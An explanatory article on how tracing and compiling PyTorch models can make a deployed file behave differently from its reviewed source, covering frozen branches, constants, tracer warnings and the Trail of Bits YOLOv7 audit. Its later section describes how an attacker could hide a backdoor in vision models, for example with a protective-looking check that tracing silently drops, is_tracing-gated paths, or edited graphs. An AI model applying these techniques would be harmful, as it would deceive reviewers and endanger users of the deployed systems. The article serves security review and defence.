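# Models whose behaviour changes after tracing or compilation: how a saved PyTorch file can differ from the source code a reviewer reads

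## What is in a PyTorch model, and why is it converted before deployment?

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building, training and running neural networks, developed by Facebook's AI research group. A PyTorch model begins as a Python program and a large set of numbers produced by training. Organisations often use a tool to convert the program into a separate file, and deploy that file instead, so that the model runs faster or can run on machines without Python. The conversion should leave the model's outputs unchanged, but sometimes it doesn't, and then someone who has read or tested the original program may know little about the deployed file.

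### Code and weights

The data in a neural network takes the form of tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a row of measurements, a grey-scale image or a stack of colour images. An operation takes one or more tensors and returns another, for instance by adding two of them together. A network is a series of operations, some of which use numbers learned in training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write one layer of a standard network as

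aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and φ is a simple non-linear function. Strictly, w holds the weights and b the biases, but "weights" commonly covers both, and does so here.

Take a network with a single layer, two input numbers and one output. Let w be (1, −2), let b be 1, and let φ be ReLU, a threshold that replaces any negative number with zero. On the input (5, 1) the multiplication gives 3, the addition gives 4, and the threshold leaves 4 as it is. On the input (2, 3) the same steps give −4, −3 and finally 0. In PyTorch the code for this is three lines long:

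```
def forward(self, x):
    t1 = torch.mm(x, self.w)
    t2 = t1 + self.b
    return torch.relu(t2)
```

The values of w and b are not in these lines. They are usually stored in a separate weights file, which PyTorch users save from an object called a state_dict. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) describes a state_dict as a dictionary that maps each layer to its tensors. Its example is a small image classifier with ten tensors, containing 62,006 numbers in total. The classifier's code also applies ReLU four times and shrinks the image twice, but these six steps have no entries in the dictionary because they involve no learned numbers.

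A model's behaviour therefore depends on its code as well as its weights file. If somebody deletes the threshold from the three lines above and keeps the same w and b, the input (2, 3) gives −3 instead of 0. PyTorch can also save the "entire model", but Inkawhich points out that the saved file then contains a path to the Python class and not the class itself, so the code must still come from somewhere else at loading time.

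The source model consists of code and weights, and Python runs it directly, which PyTorch calls eager mode. Each computation finishes before Python moves to the next line, as *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) illustrates with the addition of two numbers. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, present this as a deliberate choice to help researchers, who can put a print statement or a debugger anywhere in a model to inspect intermediate values.

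They also describe how PyTorch splits work between processors. Python, with some C++ code, works out the branches and loops on the computer's main processor. The GPU, the chip that usually does the heavy arithmetic, receives only a linear sequence of operations. If the source contains an "if", the sequence for a given input contains only the operations on the path that Python took.

### Why anyone converts a model

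A graph is a fixed list of tensor operations, with their inputs and outputs, that can run without the original Python code. For the small network it looks like this:

```
t1  = multiply(x, w)
t2  = add(t1, b)
out = threshold(t2)
```

This example is harmless because the graph matches the source line for line. The source of a larger model has helper functions, settings and branches, which the graph flattens into operations.

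One reason to convert a model to a graph is speed. In eager mode, PyTorch handles one operation at a time, which, as *PyGraph* (2025) notes, limits what a compiler can optimise. A compiler here is software that turns a model's graph into faster code for particular hardware. With the whole list of operations available, it can fuse the multiplication, the addition and the threshold into one step and avoid writing t1 and t2 to memory.

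The other reason for converting a model is to run it without Python. According to ONNX Runtime's *Inference PyTorch Models*, documentation for a competing way of running models, the Python runtime, PyTorch and their dependencies take up several gigabytes, which is awkward on a phone. Paszke and colleagues also mention mobile devices, as well as the game engine for StarCraft, as places where Python is inconvenient. Python's global interpreter lock is a further problem on servers because it lets only one thread execute Python code at a time.

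### Four routes from source to deployment

A converted model is the output of any of these conversions, whether a graph or an executable. PyTorch has four main ways to make one.

Tracing runs the source model once on an example input and records the tensor operations the model performs. According to PyTorch's manual page for *torch.jit.trace*, users can save the recording and load it on a machine without Python, but tracing is only correct for models whose operations do not depend on the data.

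Scripting translates the Python code itself, including its branches and loops, rather than recording one run. Developers can combine it with tracing. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a traced model calls a scripted function, and the converted model keeps the branches inside that function. Both methods produce TorchScript, PyTorch's older format for saving a model as a program. PyTorch's *TorchScript* (2018) now lists the format as deprecated in favour of torch.export.

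With torch.export, the developer again supplies sample inputs, and the tool produces one complete graph before deployment. PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) shows several examples. Each line of a graph gives an operation and the size of the resulting tensor, with a comment recording the source line it came from. If the tool reaches code it cannot trace, it stops with an error.

The fourth route, torch.compile, compiles the model while the program is running. When the program first calls the model, a component called TorchDynamo analyses Python's bytecode (the low-level instructions Python produces from source code) and extracts a graph, and a compiler generates fast code from it. The graph comes with guards, which PyTorch defines as the conditions under which the graph is valid. When TorchDynamo reaches code it cannot trace, ordinary Python runs that part, and a new graph begins after it.

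Tracing, scripting and torch.export all give the developer a file to ship. In normal use torch.compile does not, because it builds its graphs and machine code on the computer that runs the model, which must have the source code and weights. PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting* gives compile times of seconds to minutes for common models and thirty minutes to a few hours for larger ones. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) describes a related tool that compiles in advance, turning an exported graph into a shared library, a file of machine code that a C++ program can load and call without Python.

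A reviewer who receives "model.pt" cannot tell from the name whether it holds weights or a program. Inkawhich gives .pt and .pth as the usual extensions for both weights files and whole saved models, and an older version of the same PyTorch tutorial also uses .pt for a TorchScript program. The newer .pt2 extension is used for both exported graphs and AOTInductor's compiled packages.

### Backdoors and triggers

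A difference between the source code and the converted model may be only a nuisance, but backdoors make it a security concern. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues, who worked with a detector for US traffic signs. They added altered copies of images to the training set, each with a false label and a patch about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. When the patch was a yellow square, the trained model classified 90.3 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a model trained without the altered images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near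 their office and photographed it, and the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits this work as the first backdoor poisoning attack. NIST's glossary definition of *backdoor poisoning attack* is broader than the traffic-sign case because it covers any behaviour the adversary selects, not only a wrong label.

The backdoor in the traffic-sign model lay entirely in the weights because the user normally specifies the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect, and an attacker who supplies only weights cannot change it. Gu and colleagues therefore set aside the more obvious design, in which a second network detects the trigger and a final layer then overrides the normal answer. A converted file, however, contains its own list of operations, so the recipient cannot assume, without checking, that its architecture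 matches the one in the repository. NIST lists architectural backdoors, in which the attacker modifies the model's structure, alongside those that come from poisoned training data.

### Hostile code and hostile predictions

A malicious model file can do harm in two ways that people often confuse. It may run hostile code on the computer that loads it, for example to steal passwords. Or it may perform only arithmetic but return wrong answers on inputs the attacker chose.

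Most of the advice on untrusted models in PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version released with PyTorch 2.6.0, concerns hostile code. It warns that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code", and recommends distributing weights and Python code separately and running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It also favours safetensors, a restricted file format for weights. The format matters because PyTorch's ordinary save function uses pickle, Python's own method of storing objects, and loading a pickle file can execute code hidden in it. A setting called weights_only restricts what the loader will accept, and the policy describes it as secure as far as its writers know. However, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an advisory with a severity score of 8.8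 out of 10, describes how a crafted weights file could corrupt memory, and potentially run code, even with the setting switched on.

These precautions do very little against hostile predictions. The traffic-sign backdoor consists of ordinary learned numbers, so a valid safetensors file could contain it. It would also work inside a sandbox, because the damage comes from the model's answer, which has to leave the sandbox to be used. Conversely, a file that steals passwords may contain an accurate classifier with no backdoor.

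Official terminology does not always distinguish malicious code from harmful predictions. NIST describes supply-chain model poisoning as models or components "poisoned with malicious code", but its example is an attack that manipulates the randomness used in training to lower accuracy on chosen classes. The code in that attack does harm by making the model predict wrongly. Backdoors that depend on conversion also do harm through the model's predictions, and a converted model can have one without accessing a password or opening a network connection.

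### What a reviewer might be given

Someone who has to approve a model before deployment may receive any of the following, and seldom receives all of them.

| Object | Usual file ending | Contents | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository source | .py | The Python code of the source model | The learned numbers |
| Weights file | .pt, .pth, .safetensors | Named tensors of learned numbers | The operations and their order |
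| TorchScript file | .pt | A program of tensor operations, with its weights | The original Python code |
| Compiled executable | .pt2 | Machine code for particular hardware | A readable list of operations |

Evidence about one of these objects may not apply to another. Suppose a reviewer reads the repository, finds nothing odd, loads the weights and measures good accuracy on ten thousand images. That is decent evidence about how the source model behaves on similar images. It is evidence about the TorchScript file only if the file was made from that code and those weights, and the conversion preserved the outputs on the inputs that matter.

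A divergence is any difference in output between the source model and the converted model on the same input. Running both on the ten thousand images would catch a divergence that shows up on ordinary pictures, but would most likely miss one that appears only when a yellow square is in the right place. An engineer can introduce a divergence by accident while converting the right source in good faith. An attacker can introduce one without any fault in the conversion, by correctly converting some other source and delivering the result under the expected name.

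## How can tracing change what a model does?

PyTorch's tracer, torch.jit.trace, records the operations a model performs in a single run on the developer's example input, without reading the source code. The converted model then repeats those operations on every input, even when the source code would have done something different.

### What the tracer records

Debian's copy of *tracer.cpp*, from PyTorch 2.6.0, contains the C++ code that does the recording. Conversion begins with an empty graph. PyTorch adds the tensors of the example input as the graph's inputs, which are the only values that can vary when somebody later runs the converted model. It also adds the model's weights, as references to where the model stores them.

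Python then runs the model normally on the example input, taking branches, repeating loops and calling helper functions. The input contains actual numbers, so each multiplication or addition gives an actual result. Whenever a tensor operation runs, the tracer adds a line to the graph with the operation's name and arguments.

To fill in the arguments on each new line, the tracer keeps a table that pairs tensors with their names in the graph. It refers to a tensor by name if the tensor is in the table, and otherwise copies the tensor's current values into the graph as a constant. Plain Python numbers, strings and booleans also go in as constants. When the model returns, the tracer marks the returned tensor as the graph's output, or stops with an error if that tensor never entered the table.

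PyTorch's *Torch Script*, an early manual page, describes tracing as recording the operators on tensors and "simply executing and discarding" the rest, so the Python code itself doesn't go into the graph. A decision that Python made during the run can therefore be lost in two ways. The graph may contain one side of an "if" without the condition, or it may contain a number that Python calculated from the example input and that should be different for the next input.

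Many models behave the same after tracing. The small network with the ReLU threshold, for example, produces the same three-line graph whatever example input the developer uses. ReLU treats negative and positive numbers differently, but it does so inside a single tensor operation, and the graph includes that whole operation. Tracing can change a model's behaviour when Python code chooses which operations to run.

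### One source, two files

Here is a model with one data-dependent branch, an "if" whose outcome depends on the values in the input x. If the largest entry of x exceeds 10, the model divides x by that entry. In either case, it returns the sum of the entries.

```
def forward(self, x):
    if x.max() > 10:
        x = x / x.max()
    return x.sum()
```

Suppose the developer traces it on [1, 2]. The largest entry is 2, the comparison comes out false, and Python skips the division. The sum is 3. Leaving aside the comparison, whose result no later operation uses, the graph is:

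```
out = sum(x)
```

Now suppose the developer traces the same source on [20, 5]. The largest entry is 20, so Python enters the branch, and the division gives [1, 0.25]. The sum is 1.25, and the graph is longer:

```
m   = max(x)
y   = divide(x, m)
out = sum(y)
```

This graph includes the max operation, so the converted model finds the largest entry of every input. The test against 10 is missing, so when given [1, 2], the model divides by 2, gets [0.5, 1] and returns 1.5.

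| Input | Source model | File traced on [1, 2] | File traced on [20, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| [20, 5] | 1.25 | 25 | 1.25 |
| [40, 10] | 1.25 | 50 | 1.25 |

Each file matches the source on its own example input and on every input that takes the same path through the code. The file traced on [1, 2] matches the source as long as no entry exceeds 10, so it will pass any test on data between 0 and 1. Both files come from the same source and tool, and they would also share the same weights if the model had any. To know what a traced file does, a reviewer needs either the graph or both the source and the example input.

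*PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (2025) shows the same kind of result with a function that adds 10 to a tensor if all its entries are zero or above, and otherwise subtracts 10. After tracing on [1, 2, 3], the converted function turns [−1, −2, −3] into [9, 8, 7], whereas the source function returns [−11, −12, −13].

Tracing can remove input checks in the same way. If the source code raises an error whenever a pixel value exceeds 255, but the example image is valid, no error occurs during tracing and the graph contains nothing that could raise one, so the converted model classifies malformed images that the source model would reject.

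These problems have been known since at least 2018. *JANUS*, a paper published that year about a rival way of building graphs, points out that converting a single run leads to incorrect results for programs with dynamic behaviour, and names tools in MXNet and TensorFlow that worked this way. Tracing has also remained in use after TorchScript. PyTorch's *Non-strict Tracing Programming Model* (2025) describes a tracer inside torch.compile that records operations as they run, and lists "silent incorrectness" as a possible result.

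A tracer needs real values to freeze a branch, and some tracers don't use them. *Torch.fx* (2021) describes symbolic tracing, in which the tool runs the code on placeholders that stand for tensors but contain no numbers. A placeholder has no value to compare with 10, so the tool stops with an error when Python reaches the "if". *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* reproduces the error, then avoids it by supplying a concrete input. The resulting function is worse than the TorchScript one, because it returns [11, 12, 13] for both the positive and the negative input.

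### Values that Python works out during the run

Tracing fixes the number of times a loop runs, much as it fixes which branch is taken. The tracer records each pass as separate operations, so the graph has as many passes as the example needed. For example, a loop that multiplies together all the entries of x becomes two multiplications when traced on [2, 3]. Given [2, 3, 5], the graph returns 6, while the source returns 30. PyTorch's older TorchScript guide shows a similar loop over the rows of a tensor, where the graph multiplies three times if traced with a three-row example and four times with a four-row example.

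Tracing a loop of fixed length does no harm. In the forum thread *Result of trace() and script() produce the same output*, a developer whose model looped over its own list of layers expected tracing to handle the loop incorrectly. The traced and scripted programs looked different when printed, but their outputs agreed to every digit shown. Tracing had written the loop out in full, which didn't affect the outputs because the number of layers was the same for every input.

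A more subtle loss occurs when a tensor's value becomes an ordinary Python number. If the division in the worked example is changed to x / float(x.max()), the source model behaves as before. But float() produces a plain number, which the tracer can only store as a constant, so a model traced on [20, 5] always divides by 20. On [40, 10], the converted model returns 2.5 instead of the source model's 1.25, even though this input takes the same branch as the example.

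Calculations in libraries outside PyTorch have a similar effect because tracing records only PyTorch operations. Suppose the source converts x to a NumPy array (NumPy is the usual Python library for numerical arrays), takes the mean there, and subtracts it from x. A trace on [1, 2] records the mean as the constant 1.5. Given [20, 5], the traced model returns [18.5, 3.5], while the source returns [7.5, −7.5].

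Tracing can also freeze shapes, but it doesn't always. Debian's copy of the tracer records a lookup of a tensor's size as an operation in the graph, so the converted model computes the size of each new input. Source code that divides the sum of x by x.shape[0] therefore converts correctly. If the developer writes int(x.shape[0]) instead, the size becomes a plain number. A model traced on a two-entry example then always divides by 2, so [3, 3, 3] gives 4.5 where the source gives 3.

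Tracing turns global variables and settings into constants. If the source multiplies x by a global called SCALE, and SCALE is 2 during tracing, the traced model will always multiply by 2. Changing SCALE to 3 later affects only the source model.

Developers often want tracing to remove unused paths. In the thread *When should I use Tracing rather than Scripting?*, one contributor describes a model with a setting that determines whether it returns one tensor or two. The setting never changes after deployment, so tracing removes only the path the model doesn't use. A reviewer still needs to know what the setting was during conversion, because the default in the repository may be different.

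Tracing can also record the choice of processor in the graph. PyTorch's guide recommends moving a model to the CPU or GPU before tracing and saving it, because the source may create tensors on a specific device during the run, and moving the loaded file afterwards "may have unexpected effects".

### Modes, randomness and changing data

Some layers, such as dropout, work differently in training and in use. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero in training mode and does nothing in evaluation mode. PyTorch users switch between the two modes by calling train() or eval() on the model. A traced model stays in the mode it was traced in, even if someone later calls eval(). If a developer traces a model with 50 per cent dropout without first calling eval(), the deployed model may turn [1, 2] into [2, 0] on one request and [0, 4] on the next.

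The problem is harder to notice with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales numbers to a standard range. In training mode it uses the average of the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training. A model traced in training mode by mistake gives repeatable answers, but its answer for one image depends on which other images are in the batch.

Which branch a trace records can depend on whether the model is in training or evaluation mode. In the thread *Yolov5 convert to TorchScript*, a developer was surprised that the project's own export script used tracing, even though the object detector's main function contains an "if". The reply was that the script probably puts the model in evaluation mode first, so that the trace follows the path meant for deployment. Tracing is reasonable there, as long as whoever runs the script doesn't skip that step.

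Tracing can turn a random number into a constant, depending on where the number comes from. PyTorch's random functions are tensor operations, so they go into the graph and produce new numbers on every run. Python's random module returns a plain number, which tracing stores as a constant. If the source code multiplies by that number and it is 0.5 during tracing, the converted model multiplies by 0.5 on every run.

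Randomness in the source model also makes it hard to measure how tracing changes the output. In *Get different results after JIT compilation optimization*, a developer compared a model with its traced version and found that 3,211,246 of 3,211,264 output values differed. A respondent then ran the source model twice on one input and found that 36,863 of 36,864 values differed between the two runs, because the code created new layers with new random weights each time it ran. Nobody could tell whether tracing had also changed the output until the developer had fixed the source.

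In-place operations overwrite part of an existing tensor instead of making a new one. PyTorch's guide lists them as a hazard. In its example, the source replaces the first row of x with random numbers, but the traced graph returns x unchanged. That example describes older behaviour. By default, the 2.6.0 tracer records the overwriting as it happened. The check that produced the guide's warning runs only with an internal option, off by default, that rewrites in-place operations as ordinary ones. Resizing a tensor in place is still a problem because TorchScript cannot represent it, and any later use of the resized tensor appears as a constant.

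A graph has a fixed layout, but containers such as lists and dictionaries can change in size or content between runs. When a model takes a dictionary of tensors as input, the tracer writes the example's keys into the graph. If a developer traces a function that adds up all the values in a dictionary, using an example with the keys "a" and "b", the traced version ignores a third key. Given a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, the source returns 7 and the traced version returns 3.

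### Code that checks whether a trace is under way

In every case so far, the source model and the converted model agree on at least some inputs, or would agree if a setting had stayed the same. PyTorch also has a function, torch.jit.is_tracing, that returns True during tracing and False when the source runs normally. With it, source code can take a path during conversion that it never takes otherwise:

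```
def forward(self, x):
    if torch.jit.is_tracing():
        return x + 1
    return x - 1
```

On the input 5, the source model returns 4 and the converted model returns 6. This difference does not depend on the example input. No test of the source model will run the line that the deployed file contains, however many inputs it covers.

The function has legitimate uses. In *Find if a module is being traced*, a developer had slightly adapted their custom operation so that TorchScript could call it, and wanted the adapted version only in the converted model. OpenMMLab, which maintains computer vision libraries, provides a helper that makes the same check in *Source code for mmengine.utils.dl_utils.trace*, with a special case for a bug in PyTorch 1.6. PyTorch's *Document `torch.jit.is_tracing()` (#67326)*, which added the function to the manual, describes it as "widely used but left undocumented".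 A call to is_tracing is therefore a reason to read both paths and check whether they compute the same thing, but it is only weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Searching a repository for that one name won't find every such check. The developer in the forum thread had been testing the type of x.shape[0], which is a tensor during tracing and an ordinary integer at other times. The reply recommended an internal function, torch._C._get_tracing_state, and OpenMMLab's helper falls back on another, torch._C._is_tracing. A reviewer should look for all of these, including in helper files and the libraries the model imports.

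### Which causes produce a warning

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.jit._trace* warns that for models that depend on their data or on outside variables, "you may silently get incorrect results on subsequent invocations of the model". It adds that the tracer "will try to emit warnings". How well the tracer succeeds depends on the cause of the incorrect results.

PyTorch can issue a TracerWarning when traced code converts a tensor to another type. Its conversion code runs when Python needs a true-or-false value for an "if", or when the source calls float() on a tensor or converts one to a NumPy array. In the worked example, the warning identifies the conversion to a Python boolean and includes the text "this value will be treated as a constant in the future". A plain number that was never a tensor triggers no such warning, because there is no conversion to detect. The tracer cannot distinguish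 a number read from a global variable or drawn at random from a 2 typed into the source.

| What the source does | What the converted model contains | Response during tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Branches on a tensor's value | The path the example took | Warning |
| Turns a tensor or its size into a Python number | The example's number | Warning |
| Passes a tensor to NumPy | NumPy's result for the example | Warning |
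| Builds a tensor from Python data | The values at conversion | Warning, often harmless |
| Resizes a tensor in place and uses it again | A constant | Warning |
| Returns a list | A list laid out as in the example | Warning |
| Returns a dictionary | Nothing, as conversion fails by default | Error |
| Takes a dictionary as input | The example's keys | None |
| Reads a global variable or setting | The value at conversion | None |
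| Behaves differently in training and evaluation | The mode at conversion | None |
| Uses Python's random module | The number drawn | None |
| Calls torch.jit.is_tracing | The path meant for tracing | None |

The last column covers only what the tracer detects while recording. By default, PyTorch then compares the traced model with the original on the example input, which can expose some of the causes that raise no warning or error during recording. For lists and dictionaries, the developer can pass `strict=False` to remove the warning and the error, but must then ensure that the layout stays the same.

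PyTorch also deliberately ignores tracer warnings that arise inside its own library, apart from the TorchScript part, because routine shape checks in its layers would trigger them constantly. This is understandable, since developers who see dozens of irrelevant warnings soon stop reading them. As a result, a branch frozen inside one of PyTorch's own layers produces no warning, while the same branch in the developer's file would produce one.

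A converted model can be correct even if the conversion produced a warning. If the source builds a tensor from the numbers 2 and 3 on every run, storing that tensor as a constant is correct, and according to the warning text, developers can ignore the warning in that case.

The person who runs the conversion sees the tracer's warnings, on screen or in a log, but the recipient of the file doesn't. According to Reed and Suo's *Introduction to TorchScript*, a saved TorchScript file contains code, parameters, attributes and debug information; the list doesn't include tracer warnings. A reviewer can ask the supplier for the conversion log, but a log without warnings is only modest reassurance because many of the cases in the table produce none.

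The written guidance has also become harder to find. The older guide had a section on cases where a trace misrepresents the code, but PyTorch's current TorchScript page has only a deprecation notice and a list of functions. Someone who maintains an old traced model and consults only that page won't see the section.

### Scripting the same model

Scripting needs no example input. Applied to the worked example, it produces a program that is, in essence:

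```
if max(x) > 10:
    y = divide(x, max(x))
else:
    y = x
out = sum(y)
```

This version returns 3 for [1, 2] and 1.25 for [20, 5], as the source does. *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* reports the same match with the source for its add-or-subtract function.

Reed and Suo compare the code that scripting and tracing produce. Their model has a component that returns its input unchanged if the entries add up to more than zero, and with the sign reversed otherwise. In the scripted version, the component's code contains the comparison and both results. In the traced version, the component contains no calculation and returns nothing, and the surrounding code uses the input without reversing its sign.

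The difference is easy to overlook because the surrounding code mentions the component by name in both versions. In the thread *Scripting vs tracing*, a reader of an earlier edition of the tutorial complained that the two printouts seemed identical apart from variable names. The person who replied agreed that the printouts don't make the difference obvious and pointed to the tracer warning instead.

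People need tracing mainly because TorchScript supports only part of Python, so scripting does not always work. Each variable must keep one type throughout. The early manual shows the error caused by a function in which r is a tensor on one path and the number 4 on the other. According to PyTorch's guide, scripted code can use the math module but no other Python modules, which rules out NumPy. The contributor whose model returned either one tensor or two could trace it but not script it. The developer with the object detector reported that scripting still failed after many changes to suit TorchScript.

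Scripting normally stops with an error when it meets code it can't translate, whereas tracing runs NumPy code without an error and stores the result. The error is better for a reviewer, but a developer with a deadline may well prefer tracing because it produces a file.

Developers can also combine the two methods. A traced model can call a scripted function and keep that function's branches. Reed and Suo do the reverse for a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, tracing a single step and scripting the loop that calls it, so the converted model handles sequences of any length. For a branch as simple as the one in the worked example, developers can instead replace the "if" with torch.where, a tensor operation that selects between two results according to a condition. The condition then becomes part of the graph, and a trace on either example gives the right answers for both.

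Scripting preserves data-dependent branches, but the converted model can still differ from the source. TorchScript's counterpart to is_tracing is torch.jit.is_scripting, which the PyTorch manual says developers commonly use to stop the compiler from translating one side of an "if". Python runs that side when it executes the source, but the converted model doesn't contain it. Developers can also mark a function as unused, which makes the converted model raise an error if it reaches a call to that function. Both features exist so that a model can keep some Python-only code, such as debugging output, and still convert. They also allow a scripted file to differ from its source on every input, even if the code has no data-dependent branches.

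## Could someone use the difference to hide a backdoor?

An attacker could release a model that misbehaves only after tracing, according to *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, a November 2023 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits. The company had audited YOLOv7, a popular object detector, and confirmed that tracing changed the model's output on at least one input. The auditors described a backdoor that would exploit such a change but did not build one.

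### The YOLOv7 audit

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of models that find and label objects in images fast enough for live video. Version 7 began as an academic project at Academia Sinica, a research institute in Taiwan, and companies have since put it into production systems. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results of the audit. Two consultants spent two engineer-weeks listing possible threats, and two others spent the same amount of time reviewing the code. The list of possible attackers includes a "malicious contributor" who controls some or all of YOLO's source code and, in one scenario, adds code that harms the model's predictions.

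Most of the twelve findings concern hostile code or crashes. TOB-YOLO-10 concerns "model differentials", the auditors' term for divergence, which they attribute to improper use of tracing. They rated its severity as medium, which covers risks to user information and reputational, legal or moderate financial harm. They rated the difficulty of exploiting it as high, meaning an attacker needs privileged access, may need to know complex technical details, or must find another weakness first. Eleven of the twelve findings have that difficulty rating, including all five high-severity ones.

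The finding lists two groups of code that tracing can misrepresent. The first is five lines in the file that defines the detector, under a heading that covers input-dependent control flow, changeable containers and in-place operations. The second is a ten-line stretch of another file, under a heading that covers operations from outside libraries and implicit type conversions. An appendix lists six more lines that use NumPy inside PyTorch modules, which the auditors say can cause tracing problems.

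Code like this is usually innocent. A copy of the detector on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows the kind of branch involved, though it may not match the audited version. The detection layer stores a grid of coordinates and rebuilds it when the image size changes. If the model has already processed an image the same size as the example used for tracing, a trace of that layer contains the old grid and no rebuilding step. An image of another size would then probably cause an error because the grid wouldn't fit. The same file has a flag called `traced` that makes the model stop before its detection layer, presumably so that other code can run that layer separately.

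The auditors also criticised how the project traces its model. Its call to `torch.jit.trace` uses a random example and `strict=False`, which removes the tracer's warning about lists and its error about dictionaries. The project also traces the model after saving it to a PyTorch file and loading it again. According to Crighton and colleagues, this practice, combined with the unusual structure of the model code, loses information such as tracer warnings. They don't explain how, but the developer is then less likely to learn that a branch has frozen.

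The auditors confirmed the divergence with PyTorch's automatic trace checker, which generated an input that gave different outputs with and without tracing. Neither the report nor the blog post describes this input or gives the size of the difference, so readers can't tell whether the traced model missed an object or moved a box slightly. In another finding, TOB-YOLO-12, the divergence is simpler: the project's detection script corrects an invalid image size but gives the traced model the uncorrected one, so the traced model crashes where the untraced model would run.

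Crighton and colleagues describe a hypothetical backdoor in which an attacker trains a model to respond in a special way to specific images, but only when deployed. They argue that this would be difficult to detect because a tester would need both the right image and the deployed model. They give no trigger or success rate. The attacker would also add "custom logic", so the scenario does not depend on the branches already in YOLOv7. The divergence they confirmed is still relevant because it shows that the project's conversion process had changed the model's behaviour without anyone stopping it.

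One of the auditors, Suha Hussain, later presented related work in which the researchers did build backdoors. The abstract of that talk, *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (BSides Las Vegas, 2024), describes backdoors made from bugs in how popular tools handle saved models.

In the short term, the audit recommends combining tracing with scripting, reducing the code that causes tracer warnings, and running the trace checker before saving the model. In the long term, it recommends replacing both tracing and scripting with torch.compile to minimise differentials.

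YOLOv7's maintainers never replied to Trail of Bits, which first wrote to them on 24 May 2023, before the audit began. It contacted them three more times by 26 July, when it gave formal notice that it would publish on 21 August. It eventually published on 15 November and filed the issues in the project's repository. None had been fixed by then. Trail of Bits had proposed a fix for one of them, but the fix dealt with how the project reads configuration files, not with tracing.

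### What tracing removes and what it leaves active

Tracing would destroy a backdoor that an attacker added to the source as a branch returning a false label whenever the image contains a trigger. If the developer traces the model on an ordinary image, Python skips the branch and the tracer records nothing from it, so the converted model has no backdoor. If the example image contains the trigger, the tracer records the false label in the graph without its condition. The converted model then gives that label for every image, which the simplest accuracy test would expose.

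An attacker can exploit tracing more effectively with a branch that looks protective. For example, a traffic-sign classifier's weights might already contain the yellow-square backdoor, while its source code greys out any bright yellow patch it finds before classifying an image. A reviewer could easily take this for a sensible way to deal with stickers or glare. If the developer traces the model on a sign with no yellow patch, the greying-out step never runs, so it does not enter the graph.

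| Image | Source model's answer | Traced model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | Stop | Stop |
| Stop sign with yellow square | Stop | Speed limit |

The source model gives the right answer even when somebody tests it with the trigger, but the traced model doesn't. Tracing removed the step that suppressed the backdoor, just as it removed the division in the worked example.

For this to work, the harmful part of the model must run on every input, as the weights do here, or the tracer may not record it. The check must be a Python branch, because tracing would preserve an equivalent check written with torch.where. The example input must also leave the check inactive.

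A branch that depends on pixel values should cause a TracerWarning, which makes the loss of warnings in the YOLOv7 project more serious. But the check could also depend on a setting. If reviewers test the source with the setting on and the developer converts the model with it off, the check disappears from the converted model without a warning.

If tracing removes a check that an honest developer wrote, such as the earlier one for malformed images, the result is an ordinary vulnerability, not a backdoor, because nobody planted it. An attacker can exploit it without controlling the source, the weights or the converted file.

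An attacker could also use code that checks whether tracing is under way, and put extra operations on the path meant for conversion. The test for the trigger would have to be written in tensor operations, which are flexible enough for this, because tracing records only the branch of a Python "if" that runs at the time. *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) describes graphs built to detect a trigger and override the model's normal answer. In the tracing version of this attack, though, a source reviewer could see both the check for tracing and the extra operations, which would be harder to explain away than a step that greys out stickers.

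### Who converts the model

What an attacker must control, and how much a source review proves, depends on who does the conversion and with what tool.

| Who converts | What the attacker must control | What a source review still proves |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher, who supplies a traced file | The file | Nothing about the file until someone ties it to the source |
| The user, who traces reviewed source | The source, and usually the weights | Where the graph's operations can come from, but not which checks remain |
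| The user, with an honest compiler | The weights | The intended calculation, but not its exact rounding |
| The user, with an altered compiler | Part of the compiler | What went into the compiler, but not what came out |

A dishonest publisher can make a saved file differ from the published source without relying on tracing, either by converting different source code or by editing the graph directly. Wickens and colleagues edited the graph of ResNet, a common image classifier, without retraining it. The edited model gave the same labels as the original on eleven ordinary photographs. When they added a red square to each photograph, the edited model labelled all eleven "tench", a type of fish, while the original still labelled them correctly. They also altered a YOLO model so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was in view. Because the trigger is a physical object, an attacker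 would not need to tamper with the video.

These models were in ONNX, another format for saved graphs, but the researchers say the method works in any such format. Their employer, HiddenLayer, also converted a backdoored graph to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference, and the backdoor still worked. A backdoor of this kind is present before and after such a conversion, so comparing the two versions would not reveal it.

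Tracing does give a dishonest publisher one advantage over editing the graph. A cautious customer might trace the published source and weights on an ordinary image and compare the result with the supplied file. That comparison would expose an edited graph, but not the loss of a protective check during tracing, because the customer's own trace would lose the check too.

When the user does the tracing, the attacker has to get the misleading check into the source, supply weights that contain the backdoor, and rely on the user to trace the model. YOLOv7 users probably would, because the project's detection script has a `--no-trace` option, which suggests that it traces on the user's machine by default. The script also uses random numbers as the example input, which would hardly ever contain a particular trigger.

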